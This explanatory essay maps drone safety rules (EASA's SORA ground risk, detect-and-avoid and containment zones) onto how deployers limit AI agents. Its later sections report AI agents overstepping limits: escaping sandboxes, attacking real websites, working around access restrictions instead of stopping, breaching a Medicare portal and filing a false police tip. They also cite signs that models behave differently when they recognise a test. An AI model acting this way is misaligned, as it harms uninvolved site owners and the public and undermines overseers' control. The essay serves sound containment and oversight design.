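The rule that grades a drone flight by the most densely populated part of its footprint also carries over to AI agents. Suppose an agent spends 99% of its time tidying test files but can also write to the payroll system. Its grade should be based on the payroll access, even though the agent looks harmless when its risk is averaged over its working hours. Alternatively, the deployer could remove that access, which would usually be easier than rerouting a drone.

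The footprint also needs a buffer, because agents can affect systems they have no direct access to. An agent that can edit a script can affect everything the script later changes, and one that can send email from a manager's account can affect anyone who would act on the manager's request. These indirect routes are harder to map than a strip of land. The maps can also be misleading. A folder labelled "test data" may contain real medical records copied there last year, much as a census map, which counts residents, may show a busy shopping district as empty.

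Other drone measures have more or less natural counterparts:

- Controlled ground corresponds to a copy of the system with no real customers in it and no connection to the original.
- Sheltering corresponds to protection that others already have, such as a bank that holds unusual payments for a day.
- Timing corresponds to running a risky update at night, when few customers are online. Fewer staff are around to notice a mistake, however, so the deployer may lose some of what it gains.

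SORA also distinguishes people who take part in a flight from those who do not. Its safety target applies to uninvolved people, while EASA expects those involved to be adequately informed and to accept the risk explicitly. An engineer who runs an agent on her own files has more or less accepted the risk in this way, but customers whose data is in the company's database usually haven't, and may not know that the agent exists.

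### Softening the impact of an agent's mistakes

If an agent goes wrong despite its limited reach, the deployer wants the damage to be small or easy to repair. The most obvious way to achieve this is to make the agent's actions reversible. If an agent mistakenly moves files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, somebody can put them back.

Undoing an action can do harm, much as a drone coming down by parachute can drift into someone. If a company restores yesterday's copy of a database to remove an agent's errors, it also erases everything staff and customers have entered since. Some actions can't be undone. A company can ask the recipients of a leaked file to delete it, but it can't make them forget what they read.

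A spending cap limits the loss from a single failure, as long as the agent can't raise the cap or start a second copy of itself with its own cap. A rate limit only slows the damage. An agent limited to ten deletions a minute can still delete 14,400 records in a day, so the limit helps only if a person or an alarm will notice the problem early enough to stop it.

In a staged release, the deployer applies a change to a small share of users first. If an agent's update to a service with a million users goes to 1% of them, a fault affects 10,000 people. On a scale where each point is a tenfold difference in the number of people exposed, this would lower the risk by two points, but only for faults that show up before the next stage. A fault that appears only on the last day of the month will get through a week-long release that ends before then.

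An example with money shows how such credits could work, and how adding them together could mislead. Suppose an agent that issues refunds can reach 2,000 accounts, and when it goes wrong it pays £50 to each, losing £100,000. Restricting it to 200 accounts cuts the loss tenfold to £10,000, which is worth one point. Capping its total payments at £1,000 instead is worth two points. Doing both still leaves a loss of £1,000, so the two measures together are worth two points, not three, because the cap already prevents most of the loss that narrower access would have prevented.

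Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, an early attempt to grade agents' actions by whether they can be undone, found that 0.8% of actions in its sample appeared irreversible. This grading is useful, but a deployer also needs to know an action's reach. Sending an email is irreversible whether it goes to one colleague or to 50,000 customers, and a reversible change to a hospital's booking system may do a good deal of harm in the hour before somebody reverses it. A grade could separate these cases by combining reach with reversibility, much as the ground score combines the number of people with the area struck.

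### The problem of a unit

The weakest part of the analogy is the kind of harm involved. SORA counts only deaths from short-lived events such as a crash. EASA explicitly excludes harm that builds up over time, such as harm from toxic emissions. An AI agent that wrongly rejects one benefit claim in fifty for six months does this slower kind of harm, and there may be no moment that anyone would call an accident.

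Harm from software can also spread after the agent has stopped, whereas a falling drone strikes a few square metres once. A leaked file can be copied any number of times, and other programs may act on a false database entry for years. Such harms have no counterpart to the 6.5 m², because their extent depends on what other people and programs do next. Unlike a drone's wingspan, an agent's permissions can also grow during a task if the agent finds a password or an employee grants it more access.

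Deaths rarely go unreported, but a company may never find out about a leak, so it could easily conclude that an agent was safe because nobody had looked hard enough. SORA's strict definition of losing control would help somewhat, because a deployer could count every time an agent left its planned limits, whether or not anyone was hurt, though the deployer would still have to detect those events.

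Even with perfect records, the deployer would be adding up different kinds of harm, such as leaked medical records and a day without a booking system. People could dispute any rule for weighing one against the other, and a single score would hide that disagreement. EASA leaves damage to critical infrastructure out of SORA partly for this reason, noting that countries may differ in how sensitive they are to it.

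A permission scheme doesn't need a single unit of harm. The deployer can keep a separate scale for each kind, such as the money an agent could lose, the number of personal records it could expose, and the hours of service it could interrupt multiplied by the number of people affected. Each scale could rise in factors of ten, as the ground score for drones does. The agent would then have to meet the strictest requirement set by any scale.

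SORA already works this way with two scales. It measures ground risk in deaths and air risk in collisions, and EASA's table combines them without converting one into the other. Each risk on its own would require a certain SAIL, and the operation gets the higher of the two. *Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (2021) adds property damage and societal impact to deaths and keeps a separate term for each. Software that has to choose a single best route must weigh these harms against each other, but an authority that grants permission can set a limit for each.

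Separate scales would also stop a deployer from using a safeguard against one kind of harm to lower the score for another. For example, a spending cap lowers the score for money but doesn't protect privacy, and a backup helps recover lost data but doesn't help with a leak. If an agent scores 2 for money and 5 for personal records, the deployer has to narrow the agent's access to those records, even if its spending is tightly capped.

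Air and ground risk are easy to keep consistent because both concern deaths. ILT checks this by supposing that a collision kills 5 people in a light aircraft or 500 in an airliner. In both cases, the air target is 0.5 deaths per million drone flight hours, half the ground target. The drone precedent is less helpful for lost money and leaked medical records, because nobody can run the same check on them. Somebody therefore has to decide how strict each scale should be, and crewed aviation has no accepted level of leaked records to start from.

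## Detect-and-avoid: noticing others and giving way

Flying over empty land does not protect the pilot of a helicopter that crosses the route at the same height. A drone pilot who is watching the drone can usually see the helicopter too and bring the drone down. Once the drone is out of sight, the operator needs other ways to prevent a collision. The operator can plan the flight so that the drone seldom meets other aircraft, which SORA calls strategic mitigation, and can detect and avoid the aircraft it does meet, which SORA calls tactical mitigation.

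### How busy the sky is

EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) divide airspace into twelve environments and give each a starting air risk class, according to how often a drone would meet crewed aircraft there:

- Class a is airspace where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, such as a block that the authorities have reserved for the drone.
- Class b includes uncontrolled airspace below 150 metres over the countryside.
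- Class c includes the same low airspace over towns, and uncontrolled airspace above 150 metres.
- Class d includes controlled airspace above 150 metres and the surroundings of major airports.

The starting classes come from experts' ratings of typical traffic, so the risk in a particular place may be quite different. EASA gives the example of an operator surveying a forest near an airport. The airspace is normally class b, but the authority raises it to class d for the week of an air show at the airport. The operator must then fit much better equipment or wait until the show is over.

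### Avoiding encounters by planning

An operator can ask for a lower class if it restricts its flights. It might fly only very low at the outer edge of an airport's airspace, where crewed aircraft do not routinely go, or only at three in the morning. The operator must collect traffic data to support its request, and the authority decides. For example, low airspace over a town moves from class c to class b only if the operator shows that traffic there is as sparse as over the countryside.

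An operator can also argue that its drone will be in busy airspace only briefly, perhaps while crossing one corner of it. There is a precedent in crewed aviation, where an airline may sometimes fly an aircraft with a broken collision-avoidance system for three to ten days until it can be repaired. EASA allows this argument but warns that it is hard to make. The argument also gets weaker as flights increase, because a thousand short crossings add up to a long exposure.

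Some planning measures, such as fixed corridors and right-of-way rules, work only if everyone takes part. EASA compares an operator that invents its own rules to a driver who does the same. If every driver did so, the roads would be chaotic even though everyone was obeying rules. An operator therefore gets credit only for rules that the authority has imposed on everyone, and these can lower the air class by at most one.

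In class a, where the risk of collision is very low, SORA requires no tactical mitigation. European law still obliges the operator to avoid other aircraft, so the operator needs some way of doing that unless the authority waives the duty.

### Resolving encounters in flight

Detect-and-avoid consists of five functions. The system detects an aircraft, someone or something decides what to do, a command goes to the drone, and the drone executes it. Feedback, in the form of fresh position data, then shows whether the manoeuvre is working. EASA suggests these figures for classes b and c:

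| Function | Class b | Class c |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | About 50% of aircraft | About 90% of aircraft |
| Decide | Follow a written scheme | Within 5 seconds of a warning |
| Command | Drone responds within 5 seconds | Drone responds within 3 seconds |
| Execute | Reach a safe low height in under a minute | Fly at 50 knots or more, climb or descend at 500 feet per minute, turn at 3 degrees per second |
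| Feedback | New data every 5 seconds, up to 10 seconds old | New data at least every 3 seconds |

Delays reduce the time a drone has to give way. Suppose a drone is flying at 25 metres per second, 100 metres above the ground, and a light aircraft is coming straight towards it at 55 metres per second. The system raises the alarm when they are three nautical miles (5,556 metres) apart. They are closing at 80 metres per second, so they would meet in 69 seconds. The data may be 15 seconds out of date, the crew takes 5 seconds to decide, and the drone takes another 5 to respond, which would leave 44 seconds to descend.

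A drone that needs 55 seconds to get down would meet the class b criterion for execution, but in this example it would still be about 34 metres up when the aircraft arrived. That might be low enough, but each delay can look acceptable by itself, so the operator needs to add up the delays for the traffic it expects, as EASA asks in class c.

For class d, EASA expects a system that meets an industry standard such as those from RTCA, a US standards body. RTCA's DO-365 is mainly for larger drones that share airspace with airliners, while ASTM International's F3442 covers smaller drones at low altitude. Under F3442, a drone is too close to a crewed aircraft, or no longer "well clear", if it is within both 2,000 feet (610 metres) horizontally and 250 feet (76 metres) vertically. DO-365 uses 4,000 and 450 feet, along with a measure of how soon the two aircraft would meet.

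### The risk ratio

EASA expresses the overall performance of detect-and-avoid as a risk ratio:

Risk ratio = collision risk with the system ÷ collision risk without it

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and 0 means it prevents every collision. EASA asks for a ratio of at most 0.66 in class b, 0.33 in class c and 0.1 in class d, and sets none for class a. These ratios take precedence over the figures for the five functions. In class b, the system may leave almost two thirds of the original risk in place because most of the safety comes from the lack of traffic.

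Suppose a drone in class c airspace would have two collisions in ten million flight hours if it never avoided other aircraft. Its system detects 90% of aircraft and avoids 80% of those, so it prevents 72% of the collisions and leaves 0.56. Suppose also that its manoeuvres cause 0.04 new collisions. The total is 0.6 collisions in ten million hours, which is below SORA's target of one for uncontrolled airspace. The risk ratio is 0.6 divided by 2, or 0.3, which is low enough for class c.

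Now suppose the drone moves to an area popular with gliders, many of which carry no transmitter that its receiver can pick up. It detects only half the aircraft it meets. If everything else stays the same, it has 1.24 collisions in ten million hours and the ratio rises to 0.62, so the same equipment is no longer good enough. All these figures are illustrative, but real equipment has the same limitation. EASA points out that a drone that finds aircraft by their transponders will not find one without a transponder.

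The strength of the evidence required also depends on the air risk class. JARUS (2019) lets an operator in class b declare that its system is adequate. In class c the operator must provide evidence, and in class d a competent third party must verify that evidence. EASA also limits how often the system may stop working, from once in 100 flight hours in class b to once in 100,000 in class d. It gives no credit for anything the other pilot might do to avoid the drone.

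### From air class to SAIL

To find the SAIL under the method EASA uses, an operator can look up the final ground score and the air class separately and take the higher result:

| SAIL | Ground score that requires it | Air class that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or less | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | – |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | – |
| VI | 7 | d |

With the credit for people indoors, the one-metre drone has a final score of 3 over scattered homes and 4 over a suburb. In class b airspace, those scores require SAIL II and SAIL III respectively.

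But the suburb counts as a town, so the low airspace above it starts in class c. Unless the operator can show with traffic data that the airspace is as sparsely used as it is over the countryside, the flight needs SAIL IV, and EASA has to verify the drone's design. In class d, the operation needs SAIL VI even if there is nobody below.

### Who gives way under Part 108

Under the current US rule for small drones, a drone must give way to every other aircraft. The FAA's proposed Part 108, still under White House review, would partly reverse this. PolicyRisk's *FAA Reopens Debate on Drones Flying Beyond Pilot's Line of Sight* (2026) describes a "presumptive" right of way for drones over crewed aircraft. The main exception is that drones would have to yield to aircraft that broadcast their position through ADS-B, which transmits their GPS location, altitude and speed at least once a second. According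 to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, drones would also have to yield in certain controlled airspace and to aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed both the drone and crewed-aircraft sides for its report *Transforming Aviation* (2026). General aviation groups, which represent private pilots and others outside the airlines and the military, pointed out that some aircraft cannot carry the standard transmitter. Gliders and ultralights may have no electrical system to power one. Some pilots who could fit one do not want to, because they worry that the authorities would use it to enforce noise rules.

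These groups want every drone to carry an ADS-B receiver and a second sensor, such as a camera or microphone, to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. AOPA notes that the proposal would also depart from existing right-of-way rules based on how easily an aircraft can manoeuvre. Balloonists and parachutists are among those it would affect most, and a balloon pilot can do very little to get out of a drone's way.

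Drone companies told GAO that receiving ADS-B is the most effective method available, and most of the waivers the FAA had approved by December 2025 rely on it. Every other sensor has drawbacks. Cameras can mistake birds for aircraft, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar is hard to move. One company argued that extra sensors could reduce safety, because a heavier drone does more damage in a collision. The case for asking pilots to broadcast is also reasonable, since one transmitter makes an aircraft visible to every drone with a receiver.

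A right-of-way rule can prevent a collision only if whoever has to give way notices the other aircraft in time. A glider pilot may not notice a small drone, and the FAA generally bars drones from transmitting ADS-B, partly because large numbers of them could overload the frequency. Drones do broadcast a signal called Remote ID, which lets police trace the operator, but it was not designed for avoiding collisions. A researcher told GAO that its range varies greatly, even among devices that meet FAA standards.

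The general aviation groups have the better case on this point for now. If neither a drone nor a glider can detect the other, giving the drone priority makes the glider pilot responsible without making anyone safer. The case for the proposal would be stronger if pilots could buy a cheap portable transmitter, which the FAA hopes to make possible. But the FAA has already written standards for one kind of low-cost beacon, and no manufacturer had produced it when GAO was preparing its report, partly because of the cost. In 2024 tests of portable devices, the signal weakened depending on where and how the pilot mounted them in the cockpit.

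On 28 January 2026, the FAA reopened public comment for 14 days on ADS-B and its alternatives. Ambrose, in *Rulemaking Watch*, calls this issue one of the thorniest parts of the proposal. A week into the comment period, GAO reported that the FAA envisioned airspace where all users share their location electronically, but had not set out the roles and technical milestones needed to get there. GAO recommended that it do so, and the Department of Transportation agreed. The FAA expects the first parts of the system to be working by about 2035, so for years drones will fly among aircraft that they cannot detect electronically.

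### What an agent has to notice

An AI agent also shares its surroundings with others. A colleague may be editing the same spreadsheet, or another company's agent may be booking from the same stock of hotel rooms. Some sites limit access with a login page or a notice that automated use is not allowed. The agent's actions also affect people who never agreed to deal with it, such as the clerk who has to read what it submits through a web form.

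Planning can prevent many of these encounters. A deployer can give the agent its own copy of the spreadsheet or schedule its work for when the office is empty. The deployer can also lock a record so nobody else can change it while the agent is using it, much like reserving a block of airspace. Like the rules of the air, locks work only if everyone respects them. A program that ignores the lock can still overwrite the agent's work.

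Reserving space protects others only if they are actually kept out of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left it connected to the open internet, and one model attacked a real company's website in four runs. A drone operator would be in a similar position if it turned off its detection equipment in airspace that nobody had closed.

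The five functions are a useful checklist for encounters that planning does not prevent. An agent about to save a document can check whether someone else has changed it since the agent opened it, decide whether to merge the changes or ask, and confirm that both sets of edits survived. Each step has a fairly clear test, and a deployer can measure how often the agent passes it.

### How others can recognise an agent

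An agent identifier can show a website owner whether strange activity comes from an agent, who deployed the agent, and how to reach that person. Many automated programs already give a name when they request a page, but any program can give a false one.

Web Bot Auth makes this harder to fake. The company behind an agent signs each request with a secret cryptographic key, and the website checks the signature against a public key. A dedicated Internet Engineering Task Force group began working on the method in 2025. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a standards initiative for AI agents that includes work on agents' identity and on how organisations authorise agents' actions.

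These identifiers resemble Remote ID more than ADS-B. They help someone trace the responsible company after an incident, but the agent cannot use them to learn who else is present or what those people would object to. A valid signature also shows only who sent a request, not whether the website's owner has agreed to it.

Deployers may also have a reason to avoid identifying their agents. If websites block every agent that identifies itself, honest deployers lose access while those that disguise their agents as human visitors keep it. Pilots worried about noise enforcement face a similar choice about whether to broadcast. Deployers are more likely to adopt an identifier if it brings some benefit, such as access to services that refuse anonymous agents.

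### Noticing without stopping

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work, including on some sites belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

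In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it may have caused the police little trouble. But Fortune and The Business Times wrote that October that it took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". EASA expects a drone's feedback to arrive within seconds. An agent's deployer may not need feedback that quickly for most tasks, but two months is too long to wait if a false statement is to be corrected before somebody acts on it.

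An agent that works around a restriction has usually come across it first, so better detection alone would not have prevented most of these incidents. The agent fails when it decides how to respond. A drone has no reason to do anything but avoid an aircraft it detects, whereas an agent may treat a restriction as another problem to solve to finish its task. In its analysis of the earlier cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that one model kept attacking even while acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm.

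A written scheme like the one EASA requires could be a partial remedy. Before the task begins, the deployer can decide what counts as a refusal and how the agent must respond, for example "if a site denies access, stop and report". This removes some of the agent's discretion, but it helps only if the agent follows the rule or something outside the agent enforces it. Suspending internet access is a sensible planning measure when a company cannot yet rely on its agents to give way.

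### Who should give way

A deployer could argue that its agent should be free to act on any website that has not posted a refusal that software can read. Many sites already have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone, though following it is voluntary. Like the proposed Part 108, this argument puts the burden on whoever has not sent the right signal. The owner of a small website who has never heard of robots.txt would be in much the same position as the glider pilot.

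It seems fairer for the agent to give way, because its deployer chose to use it and benefits from its work, while the website's owner may not know it is there. SORA similarly gives a drone operator no credit for the other pilot's efforts to avoid a collision.

This rule would make agents almost useless if taken too far, though, since an agent could not even look up a train time without asking the railway company. A workable rule would depend on the action. It could let agents read a public page at a modest pace unless the site objects, but sending a message, creating an account or submitting a form would need a clearer sign that the owner accepts that action from an agent.

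Two agents that meet also need a rule for which one gives way. If both always give way, neither finishes its task, and if neither gives way, they may overwrite each other's work. SORA offers little help because it leaves collisions between drones to a future version. Programmers have practical rules for this, such as letting the program that asked first go ahead, but agents from different companies would have to agree on one.

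### When the boundary is a matter of permission

Aviation authorities can set a risk ratio because they agree on what a collision is, and engineers can measure whether a drone has come within 2,000 feet of another aircraft. That measurement does not depend on who owns the drone or why it is there. Online, however, whether an action is acceptable can depend on who authorised it. An agent that logs in with a customer's password may be doing what the customer asked and still be breaking the website's terms of use.

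A deployer could still calculate a risk ratio for the clearer cases, such as file locks, spending limits and login pages, where reviewers can easily agree on what counts as crossing a boundary. Suppose it gives an agent 1,000 test tasks, each with a boundary the agent should respect. If the agent crosses 60 boundaries without a safeguard and 12 with it, the ratio is 12 / 60, or 0.2. The ratio would be less useful where two careful reviewers might disagree about what counts as a crossing, because it would depend partly on who did the counting.

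The police tip shows that the problem can extend well beyond access. A public tip form is meant to accept information from strangers, so there may be no barrier for an agent to detect. The submission is wrong because it is false and detectives might spend time on it. To avoid the mistake, an agent has to understand what the form is for and that real people will read what it sends.

For boundaries of this kind, planning ahead is more dependable than relying on the agent to notice them. A deployer can list the sites where an agent may submit information and only let it read on others. The agent then doesn't have to judge whether it should submit each form, although it could still send false information to a listed site. The deployer has to keep the list up to date, and its agents will sometimes have to leave a harmless form for a person to fill in.

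## Containment: keeping a failure inside known limits

A list of websites where an agent may submit forms is useful only if something stops the agent from submitting them elsewhere. A drone's planned route has the same weakness, because a drone that has lost its navigation will not follow it. SORA therefore requires containment, meaning measures that keep a drone inside a defined area even after something fails.

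### Four zones

EASA divides the area around a flight into four zones, one inside the next. In normal operation, the drone stays in the flight geography. The contingency volume surrounds the flight geography and gives the crew room to correct a problem. Together they form the operational volume. The ground risk buffer surrounds the footprint of that volume and is where a drone that has left the volume should come down. The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer, and the drone should reach it only in a fly-away, when it keeps flying and nobody can stop it.

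If the drone leaves the flight geography, the crew must use a contingency procedure to bring it back or land it. If it also leaves the contingency volume, the operator has lost control and must end the flight at once, even if that means making the drone fall. The outer edge of the buffer has no further procedure, because the drone should be on the ground by then.

EASA gives sample formulas for the size of each zone. Suppose the one-metre drone from the earlier examples has several rotors, flies at 25 metres per second and normally stays below 100 metres. The operator allows 7 metres for navigation and mapping errors, 25 metres for the pilot's one-second reaction time and 32 metres for braking, so the contingency volume is 64 metres wide. The drone may also climb to about 150 metres while it stops, and it could fall from there. Under the simplest rule, this makes the buffer 151 metres wide.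 The operator therefore has to set aside about 215 metres on each side of the planned route.

The adjacent area is much larger. It extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. At 25 metres per second, the drone covers 4.5 km in that time, so the operator uses the 5 km minimum.

For the adjacent area, EASA uses the average population density instead of the highest, because it assumes a runaway drone is equally likely to head in any direction. Around a short flight, this area covers roughly 80 km². If it contains a town of 8 km² with 5,000 people per km², and the rest is farmland with 40 people per km², the average is only about 540. An operator could try to lower the average by changing the boundaries of its flight area, so EASA tells operators not to include land they do not intend to use. It also requires a separate check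 for outdoor crowds within 1 km of the operational volume.

### Three levels of containment

At the low level of containment, no probable single failure in the drone or in an outside service such as satellite navigation may take the drone out of its operational volume. A failure is probable if it is likely to happen at least once in the part's lifetime. Alternatively, the chance of the drone leaving its volume must be below one in 1,000 per flight hour.

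The medium level sets the same limit and adds that no single failure of any kind may carry the drone past the buffer. A frozen autopilot cannot end the flight, so the drone needs something else that can. One option is an independent flight termination system, which ends the flight when the drone leaves its volume. Another is a tether, provided it is short and strong enough and the propellers cannot cut it.

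At the high level of containment, the buffer rule stays the same, but the chance of leaving the volume must be below one in 10,000 per flight hour. The alternative is to show that even a remote single failure would not take the drone outside the volume. A remote failure is one that probably won't happen to any particular drone but may happen several times across all drones of that type.

The evidence requirements also get stricter as the containment level rises. For low containment, the applicant can declare that the drone complies, with a short explanation from the designer and a test of the procedure for ending the flight. Medium containment requires supporting evidence, such as flight tests or a validated simulation. For high containment, EASA has to verify the drone's design, however low the SAIL.

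These limits still allow quite a few escapes from the operational volume. The fleet of a hundred drones in the earlier example flies 1,000 hours a day, so one drone would leave its volume every day at the low and medium limit, and one every ten days at the high limit. Much of the protection therefore comes from ending the flight promptly and having a buffer where the drone can fall.

Stronger containment can create extra work for the operator. At the medium and high levels, the buffer has to account for wind, system delays, and how the drone behaves when its flight is terminated. If this makes the buffer wider, more people may fall inside it, and the operator then has to recalculate the ground risk class or shrink the flight area.

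### Why a less proven drone needs stronger containment

The required level depends on the drone's size, the SAIL and who is nearby. For a drone up to one metre across, EASA requires the following levels if the adjacent area has fewer than 50,000 people per km² on average:

| SAIL | Crowds under 40,000 within 1 km | Crowd of 40,000 to 400,000 | Crowd over 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I or II | Low | Medium | High |
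| III | Low | Low | Medium |
| IV to VI | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose the one-metre drone is inspecting a power line over scattered homes at SAIL II, 800 metres from an open-air concert with 50,000 people. The operator needs medium containment. If the same drone flew over a suburb at SAIL IV, low containment would be enough near the same concert.

This follows from how often each operation is allowed to lose control. The Dutch inspectorate ILT lists limits of one loss of control in 100 hours at SAIL II and one in 10,000 hours at SAIL IV, and it counts leaving the operational volume as a loss of control. An operator that meets the SAIL IV limit therefore already keeps its drone inside the volume about as reliably as high containment would require. At SAIL II, even low containment has to keep the drone inside its volume in at least nine out of ten losses of control, but the drone may escape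 in the tenth, which is more serious when a large crowd is nearby.

SORA does not cover some combinations of drone size, SAIL and nearby crowd. For example, an operator cannot fly a three-metre drone at SAIL III or below next to a crowd of more than 400,000. The operator can move the flight, wait until the crowd has gone, or meet the requirements of a higher SAIL.

An AI model with little track record should likewise start with strict limits, even if its task looks modest. Unlike a drone, however, an AI model may get better at escaping its containment as its engineering improves. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) warn in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that more capable models are better at finding ways out and can do more serious things once outside. A deployer that loosens the limits for a reliable model should therefore consider carefully whether to give its more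 capable successor the same freedom.

### Limits that the agent does not control

The usual way to contain an agent is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The deployer can also restrict which addresses the agent may contact and give it narrow credentials, meaning passwords or keys that open only what the task requires and expire when the task ends. Like a drone's tether, these limits hold even if nobody notices that something has gone wrong. The agent must not be able to loosen them, just as the drone's propellers must not be able to cut its tether.

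A cut-off is more like a flight termination system, since it has to detect that the agent has exceeded a limit and then stop it. A program outside the sandbox could monitor the agent's network traffic and, if the agent contacts a forbidden system, end its session and cancel its credentials. If the agent ran the cut-off itself, one reasoning mistake could both make it exceed the limit and keep it from stopping.

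A deployer could also set up zones. Suppose an agent compiles a monthly sales report. Its flight geography is this year's sales database, which it can read but not change. Last year's archive is its contingency volume, so opening it sends an alert and the agent must return to the current data. Any attempt to reach another system triggers the cut-off.

The buffer has to cover whatever the agent has already started by the time it is cut off, such as an email to the sales team. The deployer can create this buffer by holding every outgoing email for ten minutes. The adjacent area is everything the agent could reach if the cut-off failed, and its size depends on how soon somebody would notice. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 36 actions in three minutes, but 5,760 in an unattended eight-hour night.

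Drone operators sometimes have to exclude a small area inside the flight geography, such as a school, and EASA expects them to put a contingency volume and a buffer around that area too. A salary table inside a database that the agent may otherwise read needs a similar margin, and the safest way to create one is probably to move the table to another database.

EASA's single-failure test does not cover errors themselves, and this gap matters more for agents than for drones. EASA defines a failure as an event that keeps a component from working as intended, so an error may cause a failure but does not count as one. EASA covers software separately by requiring developers, at the medium and high levels, to follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could directly take the drone past its buffer. It is hard to see an equivalent standard for the judgement of an AI model, which nobody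 writes line by line. A deployer would do better to assume that the model will eventually make a bad decision, and to check that the other limits hold when it does.

The cybersecurity tests that Anthropic accidentally ran with an internet connection failed that check. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests. A misconfiguration had removed the technical barrier, leaving only an instruction that wrongly told Claude it was offline.

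Anthropic also took until August to find an incident from January 2026, because its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that had internet access. Deployers can catch unintended access earlier by testing the boundary before the agent starts, for example by running a simple program inside the sandbox that tries to open a website and should fail.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the OpenAI disclosure that prompted that search. Several OpenAI models had left an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Both companies had therefore been wrong about where their test environments ended.

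### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed both public and non-public files on the portal, which is run by the government agency Services Australia, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

Emails and text messages released to parliament show that OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the breach took place between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)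 OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs.

Even then, OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security problems, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The known harm was limited. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted any data, or kept a way back in. But the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server. The portal handled statistics, so its contents may have limited the harm as much as any restriction on the agent did.

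By SORA's standards, the situation was already abnormal before the agent reached the portal, because the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It should have reported this or given up. It ran without the safeguards OpenAI usually puts on its public models, so it needed stronger outside limits than a public model would, much as a drone at SAIL II needs them when it flies beside a large crowd. OpenAI also needed a quicker way to reach the people affected. A deployer whose agents use the open internet can decide beforehand who will warn the owner of another system, and how soon.

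### How often models use a way out

Anthropic has tested what its models do when they can escape their sandbox. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less likely to escape in controlled tests than earlier models.

Later that month, O'Rahilly and Kaviani described Siren, a test in which Anthropic gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something outside that would help it finish. Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). A sounder sandbox surrounds each flawed one to protect real systems. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to use what is outside.

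The newer models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They went on to use what they found without reasonable authorisation in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for the earlier Mythos 5. The first measure would be the relevant one for drone containment, since a drone that leaves its volume has escaped regardless of what it does next, and the newer models still do badly on that measure.

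Some attempts to reach outside the sandbox may be innocent, because a model may not know where its sandbox ends. When Anthropic's instructions described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access, these attempts fell by 68% to 96%. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting holes and a check on each command before it ran. With all three measures in place, unjustified use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Clear instructions take little effort to write, so there is little reason to leave them out, but 杨 reports Anthropic's warning that they don't replace configuring the sandbox correctly.

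A deployer cannot compare these rates with SORA's limit of one in 1,000 per flight hour, because every Siren scenario starts with a hole in the sandbox and a reason to use it. How often agents escape in practice also depends on how common such holes are. Suppose a deployer runs 10,000 tasks a day, and one in 1,000 has a hole in the sandbox and something useful outside. An agent would use a hole without authorisation about once every six days at a rate of 1.6%, and two or three times a day at 25.8%. Fixing half of the holes would halve the number of escapes in either case.

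The low rates may also partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic's automated audit found signs that this awareness affected Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic offers little estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour, so it is unclear how much to discount the results. A sandbox with no way out contains a model whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

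Better behaviour also may not reduce the danger if agents are given more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which Anthropic would have refused to do a year earlier. Unjustified use fell from 25.8% to 1.6%, a factor of about sixteen, so the expected damage would be unchanged if each case did sixteen times as much harm.

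### When stopping is not the safer choice

Flight termination makes sense only if a drone that has crashed inside its buffer is less dangerous than one flying outside its volume. That is a reasonable assumption for a small drone over a thinly populated area, but nobody would fit an airliner with a device that brought it down for crossing a boundary. In some tasks, stopping an agent abruptly can likewise do more harm than letting it continue outside its limits.

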